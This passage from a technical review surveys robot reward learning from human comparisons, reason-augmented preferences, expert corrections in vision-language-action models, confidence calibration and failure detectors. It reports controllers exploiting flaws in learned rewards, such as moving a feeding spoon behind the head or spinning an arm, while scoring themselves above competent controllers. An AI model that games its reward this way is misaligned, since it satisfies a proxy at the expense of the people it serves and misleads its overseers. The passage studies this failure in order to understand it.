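The last column shows that in all three tasks, the first controller scored higher under the learned reward than the controller that actually did the job. This rules out insufficient training as the explanation for its failure. A robot that monitored itself with this reward would have rated its own performance above that of a competent feeder.

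The feeding task shows how this happens. The true reward penalises the distance between spoon and mouth, but the network learned to penalise something closer to the signed difference. At 20 cm in front of the mouth, both measures are 20, and at the mouth both are 0. At 20 cm behind it, the distance is 20 again, but the signed difference is −20, a lower penalty than for reaching the mouth. Nearly all the training paths approached from the front, so the comparisons hardly distinguished the two measures. The test comparisons came from the same mixture of expert and random behaviour, so they had the same weakness. The error appeared only when the controller searched for the highest score and moved the spoon behind the head.

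In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun. High joint speed was weakly correlated with high reward in the training data, and the controller drove the joints far faster than they had ever moved in that data.

More comparisons helped some tasks more than others. Feeding success rose from 5.7% with 780 comparisons to 60.3% with the full set, but scratching success never exceeded 1.3%. Increasing the network's size also had mixed effects. The larger network matched the true reward better than a smaller one on states from the training data (a distance of 0.210 against 0.233, where 0 means equivalent) but worse on states that the controller reached by optimising (0.707 against 0.598). On feeding with the full data, however, performance improved steadily with network size. For a simulated running robot whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, the reward learned from the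 full set correctly scored the good controller higher.

Tien and colleagues also tried to fix this by collecting new comparisons that included the controller's latest paths. After 50 rounds, the network still predicted comparisons well, but the controller still performed poorly. They describe this experiment as preliminary.

Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds greatly improved results on the reaching task. This finding qualifies the advice from Milli and colleagues to err on the side of too many features, which came from a simulation with independent features. When an irrelevant input rises and falls with a relevant one, the data contain much less evidence that the robot should ignore it.

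A missing feature also remained harmful. In one version of the feeding task, the robot succeeded 97.3% of the time with a learned reward. When the researchers hid the information about the food, success fell to 4.0%, and the robot brought the spoon to the mouth after spilling the food. A controller trained on the true reward still succeeded 99.0% of the time without that information, so the robot could do the task without it but couldn't learn the goal from comparisons.

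These were small networks in simulation, and far larger models have appeared since, but the mechanism doesn't depend on size. It needs only training data in which a wrong objective and the right one nearly always agree, and a robot that then looks for situations where they differ.

### Asking for the reason

A choice between two paths conveys at most one bit of information, so many reasons could explain it. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReCouPLe, a method that adds a short reason to each choice, such as "because the cube is larger".

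A language model that the training leaves unchanged turns the task description into a list of numbers θ and the reason into another list ψ. A trainable network turns the path into a third list φ, and the reward is φ·θ. ReCouPLe splits φ into a part that points along the reason and a remainder at right angles to it:

part along the reason = (φ·ψ ÷ ‖ψ‖²) × ψ.

The reward splits in the same way. Suppose someone prefers a path where the robot picks up a large red cube to a path where it picks up a small blue one, and gives size as the reason.

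| Path | Reward along the reason | Reward from the remainder | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large red cube | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| Small blue cube | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.4 |

An ordinary comparison method would treat this result as correct because the preferred path has the higher total. But 1.6 of the 2.2 difference comes from the remainder, which could be colour. ReCouPLe trains the network so that the part along the reason predicts the choice by itself. The stricter of its two versions also adds a penalty for any difference in the remainders, here 1.6² = 2.56. The looser version only encourages the difference along the reason to be larger than the difference in the remainders. Another training term keeps the remainder from shrinking to zero, because it may contain other useful information about the task.

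The researchers tested this on four simulated tasks with a larger and a smaller cube. The larger cube was always red in two tasks and always blue in the other two. They trained a reward from images, then swapped the colours and counted how often the learned reward still favoured the path with the larger cube.

| Training | Pick | Push | Place | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each task alone, no reasons | 16.7% | 61.0% | 46.0% | 5.3% |
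| Four tasks together, no reasons | 53.3% | 86.7% | 83.3% | 58.7% |
| Four tasks together, ReCouPLe (strict) | 96.0% | 100% | 100% | 98.0% |

Part of the improvement comes from combining tasks in which colour points in opposite directions, and the rest comes from the reasons. The gains were smaller when the network received simple measurements instead of images, and on the pulling task the strict version did worse than training without reasons (86.0% against 90.7%). On a new task that shared some reasons with the training tasks, accuracy was 66.3% with reasons and 54.7% without them (guessing would give 50%).

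People wouldn't have to explain every choice. With reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons, ReCouPLe still chose correctly in 78.3% of picking comparisons after a colour swap, compared with 54.0% for a network trained on that task without reasons.

However, a program, rather than a person, generated both the choices and the explanations from the true reward. Someone watching a robot arm may prefer a path without knowing why, or give a sensible but incomplete reason. Hwang and colleagues list noisy and costly reasons among the method's limitations, along with the lack of tests on real robots. ReCouPLe also has no step for detecting missing reasons. If the person at the table says she prefers a path "because it's smoother" and doesn't mention her distance from the cup, training will discourage the model from using distance to explain her choice.

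### Corrections to models that have no separate objective

Many of the newest robots use a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and produces the robot's movements directly, rather than learning an objective first and then planning with it. People still correct these robots, usually by briefly taking over the controls, and the corrections become training data.

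Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe how the company Physical Intelligence does this. The robot attempts a task many times, sometimes with an expert who takes over when it goes wrong. Human raters judge each attempt on several measures of quality, and the researchers combine the ratings into a label of success or failure. A second network, the value function, learns to predict how many steps remain until success. The researchers use it to calculate whether each action helped:

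advantage = (steps predicted before) − (steps taken) − (steps predicted after).

If the value function predicts 100 remaining steps, the robot takes 10 steps, and the new prediction is 80, the advantage is +10. Actions with an advantage above the task's threshold get the label "positive", and the rest get "negative". The main model trains on all the actions, with the label as an extra input, and always receives the "positive" label during deployment.

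Suppose an expert takes over the coffee task and swings the cup away from the person's body. The detour takes 10 steps and leaves 95 to go, so the advantage is −5. If raters only check whether the cup arrived safely, their ratings contain nothing that would train the value function to score the detour as an improvement.

The system keeps such a correction because it labels every human correction "positive", whatever the value function predicts. Amin and colleagues call this reasonable on the assumption that experts "always provide good corrective actions", though they also write that even experts can't guarantee consistent quality. As in fixed-β learning, the robot treats every correction as equally reliable, including the slight dip of the cup that came with the detour.

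In the company's own measurements, the training more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved failures on the hardest tasks, which were folding varied laundry and making espresso. Success rates reached 90% or more on every task except the varied laundry.

In one test of something close to a missing feature, the robot often folded a T-shirt with its collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, without any corrections, it folded the shirt properly 97% of the time. The robot didn't need the collar on an internal list of features to learn this, but the researchers had to make an upward-facing collar part of the definition of success.

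*BEE* (2026) builds on a method that freezes the large model and trains a smaller one to adjust the actions the large model proposes. It focuses on how human corrections should guide those adjustments.

### Confidence in what?

Vision-language-action models can also report confidence, but it is defined differently from situational confidence. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) defines a model's confidence as the probability that the robot will complete the task. A well-calibrated model succeeds, for example, in 80% of the attempts for which it reports 80% confidence.

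They studied models that choose each movement from a fixed set of options, much as a language model chooses words. Their basic confidence score is the average probability that the model gives to the options it selects. They tested four models in simulation, in 22 combinations of model version and task set, with 500 attempts each. The average gap between confidence and success ranged from 4.6 to 38.1 percentage points. The largest gap came from a model that succeeded in 53% of attempts, but another model that succeeded in 97% of attempts on one task set still had a gap of 16 points.

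The score was usually most reliable around the middle of a task. Near the end, a robot that had already failed beyond recovery could still be confident in its next movement. For example, it may have high confidence in how to move its arm towards the rack after knocking over the bottle it was supposed to put there.

Averaging the confidence score over 20 rewordings of the instruction reduced the calibration gap by up to about 40%. Adjusting the score separately for each direction of movement also helped. Zollo and Zemel caution that their results come from simulation, mostly on familiar tasks, and that they haven't validated their score for models that generate continuous movements, such as π∗0.6.

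Other methods predict failure from signals inside the model:

- *SAFE* (2025) trains a detector on the model's internal features from successful and failed attempts, then tests it on new tasks.
- *VLA-FAIL* (2026) needs no failed attempts. It measures how far the model's internal state is from its training data and whether successive plans contradict each other.
- Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, also predict the type of failure. Their limits on missed failures and false alarms held in up to 86% of runs on unseen tasks, compared with at most 21% for earlier methods.

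Such detectors could stop a robot before it drops the cup, but they take the definition of failure as given, and the person at the table may disagree with it. Suppose the robot carries her coffee 100 times and reports 95% confidence each time. The cup reaches the table safely on 95 trips, so the robot is perfectly calibrated if success means safe delivery. But on 57 of those 95 trips, it passes closer to her than she likes. By her standard only 38 trips went well, and the robot's confidence is 57 points too high.

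Further calibration against the original label wouldn't reveal this, because the label doesn't record distance from her body. If she labelled the trips herself, the same methods could learn to predict her judgement, and the score would then give some information about her intention. But she would be the one detecting the problem, as with ALGAE.

An unfamiliar scene might set off a warning by accident. If the training data contained few people sitting at tables, a detector like the one in *VLA-FAIL* could react to someone sitting at one. It would stop reacting once such scenes became common in the data, whether or not the robot had learned to keep its distance from people.

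### When several models agree

Another common way to estimate uncertainty is to check whether several models agree. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) does this with little compute by making slightly altered copies of one model and measuring how much their actions differ. Disagreement is a useful warning because it means training did not determine which action to take, but agreement is much less informative about whether the models represent what a person wants.

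On the pulling task in the cube experiment, networks trained from images without reasons were right in every comparison before the colour swap. Afterwards, three training runs with different random starting points were right in an average of 5.3% of comparisons. If all three faced the same comparisons, at least one was right in no more than 3 × 5.3 = 15.9% of them. All three were then wrong in at least about 84%, and because there were only two possible answers, they agreed on the wrong one. Different starting points didn't help because every run had learned from data in which the larger cube was always red.

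How reassuring it is that models agree depends on how likely they would be to agree if they were wrong. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the training data single out the right objective, and that three models agree 95% of the time when the data do.

| If the data don't single out the right objective | Chance that the models agree | Chance that they are right, given agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Each model guesses independently between two answers | 25% | 79% |
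| The models usually learn the same shortcut | 90% | 51% |

In the second row, agreement raises the probability by about one percentage point. Adding a fourth or fifth model trained on the same data would barely change that.

Models with different jobs can also miss the same problem. In π∗0.6, the network that controls the robot and the value function that evaluates its actions both start from versions of Google's Gemma 3, then train on the same robot data and success labels. If those labels don't account for how close the cup comes to people, the value function can rate a path highly for the same reason that the robot chose it.

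Agreement between models would be stronger evidence if their training data had different gaps. One model could learn from trips where the person sits beside the laptop, and another from trips where she sits across the table from it. Treating the laptop as a stand-in for her body would work only on the first set of trips, so the two models would probably disagree about a path that avoids the laptop but passes close to her.
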